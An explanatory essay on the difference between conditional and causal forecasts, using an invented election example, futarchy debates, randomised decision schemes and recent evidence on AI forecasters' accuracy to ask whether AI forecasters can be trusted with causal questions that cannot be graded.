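# Asking AI forecasters for causal forecasts that cannot be graded

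## What is the difference between a conditional forecast and a causal one?

A causal forecast is the probability of an outcome if someone were to bring about a particular condition. An example is the chance that a party wins an election if it nominates one candidate rather than another. Forecasting websites and prediction markets mostly collect conditional forecasts, which sound the same but give the probability of the outcome among the futures in which the condition happens. People who consult forecasters about a choice usually want a causal forecast but get a conditional one. The two probabilities can differ greatly, and can even rank the options in opposite order.

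In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested an informal way to get the causal number. His essay, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is mostly about AI forecasters, which are language models that give probabilities for future events, often using search tools and a fixed research procedure. He asked one built by the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It answered 7%, with a written rationale and 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of eight dollars. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

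Alexander writes that traders on prediction markets exploit rules that don't match the common-sense meaning of a question, and that no wording of the rules in a conditional market can express the causal statement the asker probably meant. An AI forecaster isn't trying to win anyone's money, so he briefly suggests that the asker tell it which causal statement they mean and ask it to predict that, even though there is "no ironclad way to grade you on it after the fact". He had sent a draft to FutureSearch before publication, and the company responded by adding explicitly causal forecasts to its product.

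### How an ordinary forecast gets its grade

Resolution is the decision, by rules fixed in advance, on how a forecasting question turned out. Those rules can matter more than the ordinary meaning of the question. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*, describes two markets on who would perform at that year's Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B appeared and danced, but nobody could tell whether she was singing along. Kalshi, where traders had put more than $47.3 million into the question, called the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents on the dollar for Yes. Polymarket, with more than $10 million in volume on a similar contract, ruled that she had performed. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) confirms that this ruling stood.

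That was a drafting failure, and a line defining "perform" would have prevented it. Conditional markets have a different problem that even perfect drafting would not fix, because it comes from what the grading rewards.

The standard grade for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% to sound bolder, they expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Their report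 affects only the second term, which is zero when they report their belief.

Platforms extend this to conditional questions by scoring only the forecast whose condition is met. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters on the site put this at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share and at 44% if it did not. Only one of these two branches can happen, so Metaculus leaves the forecast for the other unscored. Prediction markets get the same effect by returning everyone's stake when the condition fails.

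So the forecaster's best policy is to report P(B|A), the probability of B among the futures in which A happens. Those futures can differ from the rest in many ways besides A. A good forecaster takes all the differences into account, including those A did not cause, and the scoring rule rewards this.

### The two nominees, with numbers

In a footnote, Alexander gives an example about the next US presidential election. Suppose someone advising the Democrats on whether to nominate Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist congresswoman from New York, asks an AI for each candidate's chance of winning if nominated. The AI might reason that socialists do better in economic crises, so her nomination would suggest a crisis, for which voters would blame the Republican president. It then predicts 90% for her and 50% for him. Yet Newsom might have been the stronger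 candidate whatever the state of the economy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A crisis has a probability of 0.4. The party nominates either Ocasio-Cortez or Newsom, and it picks Ocasio-Cortez with probability 0.9 in a crisis and 0.1 without one. If nominated, Newsom wins with probability 0.95 in a crisis and 0.50 without one, while Ocasio-Cortez wins with probability 0.90 and 0.40. Newsom is therefore the better candidate either way, by five percentage points in a crisis and ten without one. Over 1,000 possible futures, the numbers work out as follows.

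| Economy and nominee | Futures | Democratic wins |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, Ocasio-Cortez | 360 | 324 |
| Crisis, Newsom | 40 | 38 |
| No crisis, Ocasio-Cortez | 60 | 24 |
| No crisis, Newsom | 540 | 270 |

The conditional forecast for each candidate counts only the futures in which the party picks that candidate. Ocasio-Cortez is the nominee in 360 + 60 = 420 futures, and the Democrats win 324 + 24 = 348 of them, or 83%. Newsom is the nominee in 40 + 540 = 580, and they win 38 + 270 = 308, or 53%. Her forecast is 30 points higher, but the comparison mostly measures the economy, because 86% of her futures contain a crisis (360 of 420), against 7% of his (40 of 580).

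The causal forecast needs a different operation, written do(A): set A by a choice, whatever would otherwise have led to it, leave everything that came before the choice as it was, and let the consequences run. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) traces the notation to a 1995 paper by Judea Pearl, and for Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, this operator is what separates correlation from causality. In the example, choosing a nominee does nothing to the economy. The crisis keeps its probability of 0.4 whichever candidate the party picks:

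- Ocasio-Cortez: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 60%
- Newsom: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.38 + 0.30 = 68%

Newsom now leads by eight points. That difference is the treatment effect of nominating him instead of her. Written out with C for the state of the economy, the two calculations differ in one factor:

- P(B|A) = Σ P(B|A, C) × P(C|A)
- P(B|do(A)) = Σ P(B|A, C) × P(C)

Both sums run over two states of the economy, crisis and no crisis. The conditional forecast weights each state by its probability given that nominee, while the causal forecast weights it by its overall probability. Switching from one set of weights to the other reverses the candidates' ranking, even though the estimates of how each would do in a given economy stay the same. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

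If the party chooses its nominee as it usually does, it wins 348 + 308 = 656 of the 1,000 futures. If its leaders read the 83% as advice and commit to Ocasio-Cortez, it wins 600. The party would have done better without consulting a forecaster, even though the forecast was correct.

The crisis in this story is a confounder, which means it influences both whether A happens and whether B happens. Lange and Kording give a more everyday example. Students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades because able students work fast, but that is no reason to advise struggling students to work less. A factor that influenced only A or only B would not skew the conditional forecast. If the party's choice had been unrelated to the economy, say because it tossed a coin, the crisis would have been equally likely under either candidate, and the conditional forecasts would also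 have been 60% and 68%.

The two forecasts can also differ without a confounder, when the outcome influences the condition. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) imagines a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise, frightening weather follows and voters demand the treaty. The treaty is then a sign that emissions have risen, so the conditional forecast makes it look harmful. Asking about an outcome that occurs well after the condition removes this problem. For example, a forecaster could predict a company's share price two years from now if the board fires the chief executive next month. Confounders can remain, however, because the firing might reveal that a hostile new owner plans to wreck the company.

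Dynomight also discusses a real market, played for internet points, on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. The price was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine, and related markets implied about 5.4% if it did not. Perhaps a no-fly zone would have led to clashes between NATO and Russian planes, and then to escalation. Or perhaps declaring one would have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and likely to do other dangerous things. Dynomight thinks the first explanation is probably right, which seems fair, but the prices are consistent with either. A NATO member deciding how to vote would have needed to know how much of the gap each explained.

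### Three requests that all begin with "if"

There is more than one kind of causal question, and English doesn't distinguish them well. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates three questions about sailors and their diet. The first is how healthy the sailors who happen to eat fruit are. The second is how healthy the crew would be if every sailor had to eat fruit. The third is whether the sailors who ate meat and fell sick would have stayed healthy if they had eaten fruit. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's framework, calls the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining.

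The second request, about a future intervention, is what a decision maker normally has in mind and what "causal forecast" means here. The choice has not yet been made, and the forecaster should assume that making it changes none of the factors that lead up to it.

The third is a counterfactual about the past, and it has a different answer even when the candidates and the economy are the same. Suppose the Democrats have nominated Ocasio-Cortez, the election hasn't happened yet, and we ask how Newsom would have done in her place. Her nomination is now a fact, so the relevant futures are the 420 in which the party picked her. It is also evidence of a crisis, which occurs in 360 of them. Newsom would have won 95% of those 360 and half of the other 60, which makes 372 of 420, or 89%. This differs from both his conditional forecast (53%) and his causal one (68%). It is also higher than Ocasio-Cortez's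 83% in the same futures, which was Alexander's point.

Now suppose that she has lost. Of the 420 futures with her as the nominee, 72 end in defeat, 36 with a crisis and 36 without. The invented numbers do not settle whether Newsom would have won, because they give each candidate's chances separately and not how often both would have lost. If the same bad luck would defeat either candidate (a weak party machine, or an unusually strong opponent), his losses overlap with hers as much as possible, and he would have won only 24 of the 72. If each would have lost for different reasons, with as little overlap as the numbers allow, he would have won 66. So his chance of having won is somewhere between 33% and 92%.

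That range illustrates a general result. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, even controlled experiments cannot by themselves answer counterfactual questions about what already happened, because no one can rerun an experiment without the drug on the same people who received it. Answering such questions requires a model of how the outcome comes about in the individual case. Someone who wants advice on a choice still to be made should avoid asking "what would have happened", since that is harder to estimate than what the decision requires.

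The first request, the plain conditional, is often the right one. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, which presents the company's causal product, acknowledges that sometimes the correlation is what one wants. A bond trader who hears that Ocasio-Cortez has won the nomination, and has learned nothing else about the economy, should move her estimate of a Democratic victory to 83%. Because she isn't choosing the nominee, what the nomination reveals about the economy is as useful to her as its effect on the race, and a causal forecast of 60% would leave that information out.

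The same goes for anyone deciding what to watch. *CruxBench* (2026) tests whether language models can come up with good cruxes, which are intermediate questions whose answers shift beliefs about a later outcome. The measure relies on today's probability being equal to the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the invented election, that gives 0.42 × 83% + 0.58 × 53%, or about 66%. News of the nominee will move the estimate up by 17 points or down by 13, so the nomination is an excellent crux, even though the choice of candidate itself changes the probability by only eight points.

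A condition can also be a fact that nobody can set. In FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the question is when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model, once assuming that the restriction arose from an honest mistake and once assuming a genuine risk of foreign access. The reason for the restriction already exists, but the user doesn't know it. FutureSearch advises using the conditional tool for "what happens if the world turns out this way" and the causal one when the user controls the condition.

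This works well as a first rule, though control is not quite the right test. Another of FutureSearch's examples is a forecast of AI labs' 2027 revenue if the US tightens its export controls on computing power in 2026. An investor in the labs wants the plain conditional forecast, which includes everything a tightening would reveal about relations with China. The official drafting the controls wants the causal forecast, and so does a voter who has no power over the policy but is trying to decide whether it is a good idea.

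## Why can a causal forecast not be graded like an ordinary one?

Suppose the official drafting the export controls gets two causal forecasts of AI labs' 2027 revenue, one if the US tightens the controls and one if it leaves them alone. The official cares about the difference between the two figures. The labs will eventually report what they earned under the policy the US chose, but nobody will ever see what they would have earned under the other. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain that once someone has chosen an action, only the forecast for that action can be checked, and the others become counterfactuals.

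Ordinary forecasts have a milder version of this problem. One election provides very little evidence about whether 70% was the right probability, but averaging scores over many elections helps a lot. More data doesn't help with causal forecasts, because people still choose A for their usual reasons.

A platform that drops a question when A fails is in effect giving a score of zero in those cases, so a forecaster who reports p expects

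P(A) × (expected score of p among futures with A) + P(not A) × 0.

As long as the forecaster can't influence P(A), only the futures where A happens affect which forecast is best to give, and in those futures the conditional forecast has the best expected score. A forecaster who gave Ocasio-Cortez's correct causal chance of 60% would expect a Brier score of 0.19 in those futures, while a rival who gave the conditional 83% would expect a better score of 0.14. A longer track record makes the rival more certain to score better. Replacing the zero with a fixed fee wouldn't change this, since the fee doesn't depend on p.

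### Letting the market choose

Confounding arises because decision makers have their own reasons for choosing A. One idea is to base the decision on the forecasts instead. The economist Robin Hanson has long advocated futarchy, a form of government in which voters decide on the goals and officials use conditional prediction markets to choose the policies. If officials commit to following the market price whatever else they believe, only the price can affect the choice.

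The price carries information too. Dynomight's 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains why with an example about bent coins. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, and a trader thinks the two are equally likely. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to her. Now suppose a scanner will measure the coin before the toss, and she gets a refund unless heads is more likely than tails. The contract is then worth 60 cents to her, because her bet will only stand if the coin is the 60% one. A market that cancels bets when the final price is below 50 cents works like an inaccurate scanner. If other traders might find out which coin it is, she should bid more than 40 cents.

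Refunding bets on the option that isn't chosen can put the options in the wrong order. Suppose traders buy contracts that pay out if a coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract and refunds bets on the other. A buyer of coin B's contract wins if others discover that it always lands heads, and gets her money back if they discover that it always lands tails, so she may pay more for it than for coin A's contract even though coin A is slightly more likely to land heads.

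Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, turned this into a real market. The organiser would reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B quickly rose to 90%. Another user set up derivative markets to close the gap, but these failed.

The experiment confirms that traders respond to this incentive. But the secret came out before the market closed, and by then, as Dynomight accepted, the prices reflected the coins' real chances. Dynomight then described a version in which the distortion can last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, the organiser reveals coin B. Otherwise nothing happens.

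Let U be the price of a coin B contract before any reveal. Half the time, the market closes first with coin B the more expensive, and the contract is worth 59 cents. The other half, the reveal comes first, and the contract has a 59% chance of paying $1. Otherwise the buyer gets a refund. Her expected profit is zero when ½(0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0, which gives U = 74 cents. Coin B's contract would cost more than coin A's even if coin B had only a 45% chance of being the coin that always lands heads, since the same calculation then gives 62 cents. If the market closed before the reveal, we would then flip a 45% coin when a 60% coin was available.

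### Why a cleverer payout doesn't help

Dynomight has a theorem showing that, for a large class of markets, no other payout would make traders bid what they believe. Let x be the price that a trader pays, y the final market price and z the outcome. The payout f(x, y, z) can be any function, except that if y ends below some threshold c, the action doesn't happen and the trader gets x back.

Suppose two traders assign the same nonzero probability to the price ending below c. They also agree about everything that happens when it ends at c or above, including how the price and the outcome vary together. They disagree only about how the action would turn out if someone took it despite a final price below c.

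For example, suppose two traders both think the price has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and that the action would succeed 70% of the time if it does. If the price falls short, one thinks the action would succeed 10% of the time and the other thinks 50%. Their overall causal forecasts are 40% and 60%. Yet any payout is worth the same to both, because they expect the same refunds and the same distribution of winnings. They will therefore bid the same amount, and the bid can't reveal which forecast a trader holds.

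Dynomight's first version assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome above the threshold. This assumption was too weak, because a payout can depend on the price and the outcome in ways that the average doesn't determine. Dynomight corrected it after a reader's comment and credits Baram Sosis.

The same reasoning applies to scores. Two forecasters could agree about every observable result, whichever candidate the Democrats nominate, and still disagree about how Ocasio-Cortez would do in the futures where the party picks Newsom. As long as the party chooses in its usual way, no score based on what happens can distinguish between them. However, the restriction on refunds matters because the theorem doesn't cover a market in which the action sometimes goes ahead despite a low price, and the most reliable fix relies on this exception.

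### What futarchy's defenders say

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces this objection to a 2015 post by Anders_H and a 2017 post by Caspar Oesterheld, who observed that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects.

Some defenders argue that prices don't need to be accurate so long as the best option has the highest one. A commenter on Dynomight's essay imagines a market on cancer treatments in which scans have a 1% chance of showing that the best treatment is to amputate the left leg. Buying the contract for amputation is nearly free, because the market will almost certainly refund it, so its price will be too high. But nobody should push it into first place without believing in it, because the market would then no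 longer refund the bet. A trader who accidentally bids a 40% coin up to 51 cents should sell rather than conclude that someone has found good news about the coin.

This argument seems right about the last person to trade. Dynomight agrees that bidders who know they are last have a reason to be honest, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second. The argument also doesn't apply when information might arrive between the trade and the decision. In the market with the daily draw, for example, a buyer who pushes coin B's price above coin A's can still make a profit on average.

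In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides, a problem he says he has been discussing since 1999. He advises announcing the time of the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

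If traders know everything relevant that the decision maker knows, they learn nothing new from the decision, and the conditional forecast equals the causal one. Once everyone could see a crisis, the conditional forecasts would be 95% with Newsom as the nominee and 90% with Ocasio-Cortez, which is the correct order. But a forecast made just before a decision is less useful than one made while there is still time to prepare. This approach also works only if the decision maker has no relevant secrets, or if insiders will trade on them. Dynomight quotes Hanson's 2013 warning that prices can be "seriously distorted" when decision makers know things that speculators do not. Forecasting later wouldn't reveal to traders what the hostile owner who fires the chief executive plans to do next.

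The Manifold newsletter treats the trick coin as a less serious problem, comparing it to gerrymandering, which is a real defect of elections but not a reason to abandon them. It argues that the example depends on three unusual features: exact knowledge of the odds, a reveal before the close, and a market that settles the decision by itself. The last two matter, but exact knowledge of the odds isn't necessary, since vague odds and partial leaks would distort prices in the same direction, though by less. The newsletter also describes a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors in which a Manifold market chose the moves and won 4–3. This is weak evidence, since a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

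### Lying about the option nobody takes

The forecasters discussed so far have been traders in a crowd. A single adviser whose forecast determines the decision has another problem, even when there are no confounders. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that influence the outcomes they are about.

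A forecast of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases and makes the forecast wrong. In an extreme case, every possible forecast makes itself wrong. Asking for conditional forecasts partly solves this problem. The forecaster gives one number for cases with distancing and another for cases without it, and both can be correct if the forecast affects cases only through the distancing decision.

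It is harder to get a forecaster to report causal forecasts honestly. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). One option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%, and the client always takes the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the client takes the 50% option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better option and 25% for the worse one, the client takes the worse option, and the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better by lying, because a 25% event is easier to predict than a coin toss. The false forecast can't be checked against an outcome, because the client never takes that option.

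Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A forecast is observationally correct if it's right for every option that has some chance of happening once the forecast is out, and counterfactually correct if it's right for the options that have no chance. The dishonest adviser's forecast is observationally correct but useless to the client. When the client always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can give honest forecasts for the rejected options a strictly better score than false ones. If the forecast may influence the choice in any way, ordinary scoring rules can even reward false forecasts for the option that does happen, when an honest report would lead the client to pick something hard to predict.

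One partial remedy is to give the adviser a share of the client's success, such as a payment whenever the project works. The adviser then wants the client to take the 50% option, but would earn the same by claiming its chance was 90%. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy corrects this, provided the client knows the minimum gap in value between any two options and keeps the bonus below it.

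Another remedy is to subtract the part of the score that comes from irreducible chance. In the example, that part is 0.25 for the better option and 0.19 for the worse one, so the honest adviser and the liar both score zero. This removes the incentive to lie but does not yet reward telling the truth about the rejected option. The client also has to estimate the chance part from repeated cases, with at least two for each option.

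### Rolling dice

Letting chance make some of the decisions is the repair that works in theory for both confounding and lying. In the 2022 list of repairs, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker does what they like, which can include following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss picks between the two options. The coin toss doesn't depend on the economy, the decision maker's private plans or the forecast, so the outcome is a fair sample of what the chosen option causes.

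The die comes up 20 in 5% of cases, and the coin then picks each option in half of those, so each option's forecast gets graded in 2.5% of cases, or one in 40. The organiser therefore has to multiply the stakes by 40 to give forecasters the same incentive as if every forecast counted.

Chen and colleagues' 2011 paper contains a more general form, which Boeken and colleagues describe. The organiser divides the score by the probability that the chosen option had of being chosen. If the client takes the preferred option except when the die roll leads to the other one, the preferred option has a probability of 97.5% and its score is multiplied by about 1.03, while the other has a probability of 2.5% and its score is multiplied by 40. Every decision can then be graded, instead of one in 20. But the client has to know these probabilities, and the unforced choices must not depend on private information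 about the outcome. If they might, it's safer to grade only the cases that the coin decided.

A strict incentive to be honest about every option requires some randomness in the decision. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues showed that the decision maker has to randomise and give every option some chance of being chosen. The paper adds that this is awkward for decisions about construction projects or loans. A lender would sometimes have to turn down good borrowers and lend to bad ones.

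If a party would otherwise pick the right nominee, but a coin flip makes it pick one who is eight points less likely to win in 2.5% of cases, its chance of winning falls by only 0.2 points on average. But few parties would accept the result of the flip once they saw it, and Dynomight hopes that NATO never decides on a no-fly zone this way.

Randomness can also be limited to the cases that would otherwise go unresolved. Scott Alexander suggested using markets to decide which banned commenters' appeals he should read. Suppose he reads only those whose price ends above 25%, the price of one appeal is now 30%, and a trader thinks the true chance of reinstatement is 20%. If she bets against the appeal and is right, the price will probably fall below 25%, so the appeal will go unread and her bet will be refunded. If she's wrong, the bet will probably stand. Pessimists therefore stay away and prices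 drift up. Dynomight's solution is to read every appeal that ends above 25% and a random tenth of the rest, with bets on that tenth settled at ten times the stakes. The expected payoff of a bet is then the same whether the price ends above or below 25%.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory), a reply to the critics, would go much further and let chance decide only 0.1% of the time. The market would cancel in the other 99.9% of cases, and the decision maker could use its prices freely. Dynomight had already proposed the same mechanism, so the two sides agree on the principle but disagree about whether it's practical.

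A firm won't spend an hour of a trader's time on a market with a 0.1% chance of paying out. The post proposes raising the prize. An organiser who would normally put up $10,000 to attract traders would instead promise $10 million, and could insure the promise for perhaps $10,010. Or they could run 1,000 markets at once and announce that all but one, picked at random, will be cancelled. Commenters object that the money would still be tied up, earning less than it would in Treasury bills, and that traders dislike so much variance. Another worries that someone could skew a price cheaply, since their bet would almost always be refunded. The post's defender answers that the larger prize would attract correspondingly larger bets against the manipulator. That's correct in expectation, but it assumes traders with a lot of money and little aversion to risk.

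Two other limits would remain even with unlimited money. The person rolling the die has to control the action, so someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't randomize whether Apple sues. And the roll can only determine what someone attempts. A writer could roll a die to decide whether to try to write the most highly rated story on a website, but the roll can't determine whether the story becomes the most highly rated.

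The post also suggests that real decision makers are erratic enough to make deliberate randomization unnecessary. It estimates that when President Trump announced his tariffs, markets showed only about a tenth of the reaction they would have had if traders had thought the tariffs permanent. Traders expected him to respond to the fall, but markets still fell because he might not. That may well be true of the tariffs, but erratic decisions are not necessarily random. A president who ignores a market crash reveals something about what else he might do, which is the sort of confounder the coin flip was meant to remove.

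### Close elections and control variables

When researchers run a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a platform can grade forecasts of the result in the ordinary way. Dynomight suggests collecting a hundred proposals for expensive trials and opening a market on the result of each. Funders would then run five of the trials, chosen at random, pay the successful bettors, refund everyone else and use the remaining predictions to choose ten more trials.

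Nobody can hold a randomised trial of presidents, but a nearly tied election resembles one because small accidents decide the winner. Hanson has suggested a market on the consequences of electing each candidate that counts only if the vote is nearly tied. Such a market measures the effect of a candidate who wins narrowly, which might differ from that candidate's effect in general. In Dynomight's example, one candidate likes to undermine the legitimacy of elections. If the other wins narrowly, there are riots, and foreign adversaries exploit the chaos to start wars. The market would then make the winner look dangerous, even though they would have been the safer choice after a clear result.

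The remaining fix is to control for the confounder by asking separate questions. The platform asks for a forecast for each of the four combinations of nominee and economy, rather than one for each nominee, plus the probability of a crisis. It can grade all five. Anyone can then calculate the causal forecast by weighting the forecasts for each nominee by the overall probability of each state of the economy, as in the formula for P(B|do(A)).

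No platform can grade the claim that the economy is the only confounder. The method must include every important confounder and leave out factors that the choice itself influences. Dynomight dislikes it for this reason, and because so much depends on the definition of a word like "recession". Some combinations are also rare. In the invented election, Ocasio-Cortez is the nominee without a crisis in only 60 of 1,000 futures, so the forecast for that case would rarely be graded. Even so, asking separate questions replaces a vague worry about confounding with a list of specific confounders that other people can dispute.

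### How many questions it takes

Even if someone does roll the dice, so that every graded forecast is a fair test, it still takes a long time to tell a good causal forecaster from a mediocre one. Imagine many independent questions, each with a true causal probability of 68%. One forecaster always says 68% and the other always says 60%, the same eight-point gap as between the two nominees.

The comparison subtracts the better forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question. If the event happens, the difference is 0.40² − 0.32² = 0.0576 in favour of the better forecaster. If it doesn't, the difference is 0.60² − 0.68² = −0.1024, because the lower forecast was closer to the outcome. The average is 0.68 × 0.0576 − 0.32 × 0.1024 = 0.0064, which is the square of the eight-point error.

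That advantage is small compared with the luck involved. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 0.16 × √(0.68 × 0.32), or about 0.075, nearly twelve times the average. Over n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.075 divided by √n. The expected advantage equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when n is about 540. Even then, the better forecaster would pass the threshold only about half the time, since the result is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. If the gap were four points instead of eight, it would take four times as many questions.

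With Dynomight's 20-sided die, only one decision in 20 gives a grade, so 540 grades would require about 10,800 decisions, or about 21,600 if the test covered only forecasts for one of the two options. An online shop testing page designs could make that many decisions, but political parties nominate a presidential candidate only once every four years.

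## Why might it be enough to ask an AI?

Rolling dice and multiplying stakes are ways to make a causal forecast gradable. Scott Alexander suggests relying on the forecaster without grading the forecast.

The argument starts with the fact that traders are paid for predicting the resolution, not the causal number behind it. An AI forecaster that charges eight dollars for an answer earns the same whichever number it gives, so the user can describe the question they really have and the AI can answer it. On questions that can be graded, the AI has already forecast about as well as very good humans, and the causal question requires hardly any extra knowledge. In the invented election, for example, the two kinds of forecast differed only in how they weighted the two states of the economy.

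FutureSearch observes that human forecasters can give a client causal advice in conversation "without making Bayes nets in their head" (a Bayes net is a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached). The company thought its AI should be able to do the same, and says its approach comes from practice rather than theory.

One of FutureSearch's examples suggests that models already have the relevant causal knowledge. The company asked Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the US legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The answers were 62% and 8%. In its rationale, Opus 5 gave a pause only a 1.5% chance and explained that Congress would pass one only after a severe shock, which could also cause the damage. It had found the confounder without help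 and correctly answered the question it was asked, although its answers make a pause look disastrous if they are read as advice. FutureSearch notes that it didn't fix this example, so we don't know how the model would have answered the causal question.

### Where AI forecasters stand

The evidence that AI systems are skilled forecasters is recent. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction platforms. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and the best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

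The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which it admits gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the AIs keep improving while the human baseline isn't updated. Good Judgment sells human superforecasters' services, but it's right about the baseline.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench entrants with the current market price, which they are given on platform questions. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, and of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price. After a correction for running so many tests, none clearly beat it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. An entrant could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, but a causal question has no market price to copy.

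Metaculus ran a cleaner comparison between January and April 2026, in which the bots couldn't see the humans' forecasts. A team of the best bots competed against a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

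On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen thinks AIs are now close to skilled humans but calls the tournament results "more like exhibition results". AIs seem roughly as good as skilled humans at the kind of questions in these contests.

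### Does the record carry over?

The Metaculus contests asked quite narrow questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, and how much Brent crude would cost. The answers arrive within months. To do well, a forecaster has to find the relevant information, choose a sensible base rate and work out how the official source will count. The forecaster never has to separate the effect of a choice from the reasons for making it.

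A forecaster's good record gives us some reason to trust the parts of its causal forecasts that can be graded, such as the probability of a crisis. It is much weaker evidence that the forecaster will pick the right factors to hold fixed and combine the numbers correctly.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Astral Codex Ten's follow-up to Alexander's July essay, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on plain conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The AIs did not seem to fully understand the concept. Models have improved a lot since then, and the institute's experts expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually too. The experts thought AIs were still worse at it than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how AIs compare with an average smart person. If skill didn't carry over from ordinary questions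 to conditional ones, which is a smaller step, we shouldn't assume that it carries over to causal ones.

The idea that the same knowledge will serve for causal forecasts also assumes that a model's probabilities come from one consistent picture of the world. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this with stock returns. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit for one side whatever happens. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, someone can sell it two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay $1 if they win. The model would pay $1.10 for the pair and get back only $1. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about many related events and calculated the largest guaranteed profit. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. This matters more for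 a causal forecast than for a single probability, because a causal forecast combines several probabilities.

A forecaster with a good record can also do badly on a new subject. According to the same follow-up, top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and in September OpenAI announced that it had solved one.

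The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared human superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Anyone who hired the superforecasters for their proven records would have done about as well by asking an expert, though one could see it as a success that the superforecasters matched specialists in fields other than their own.

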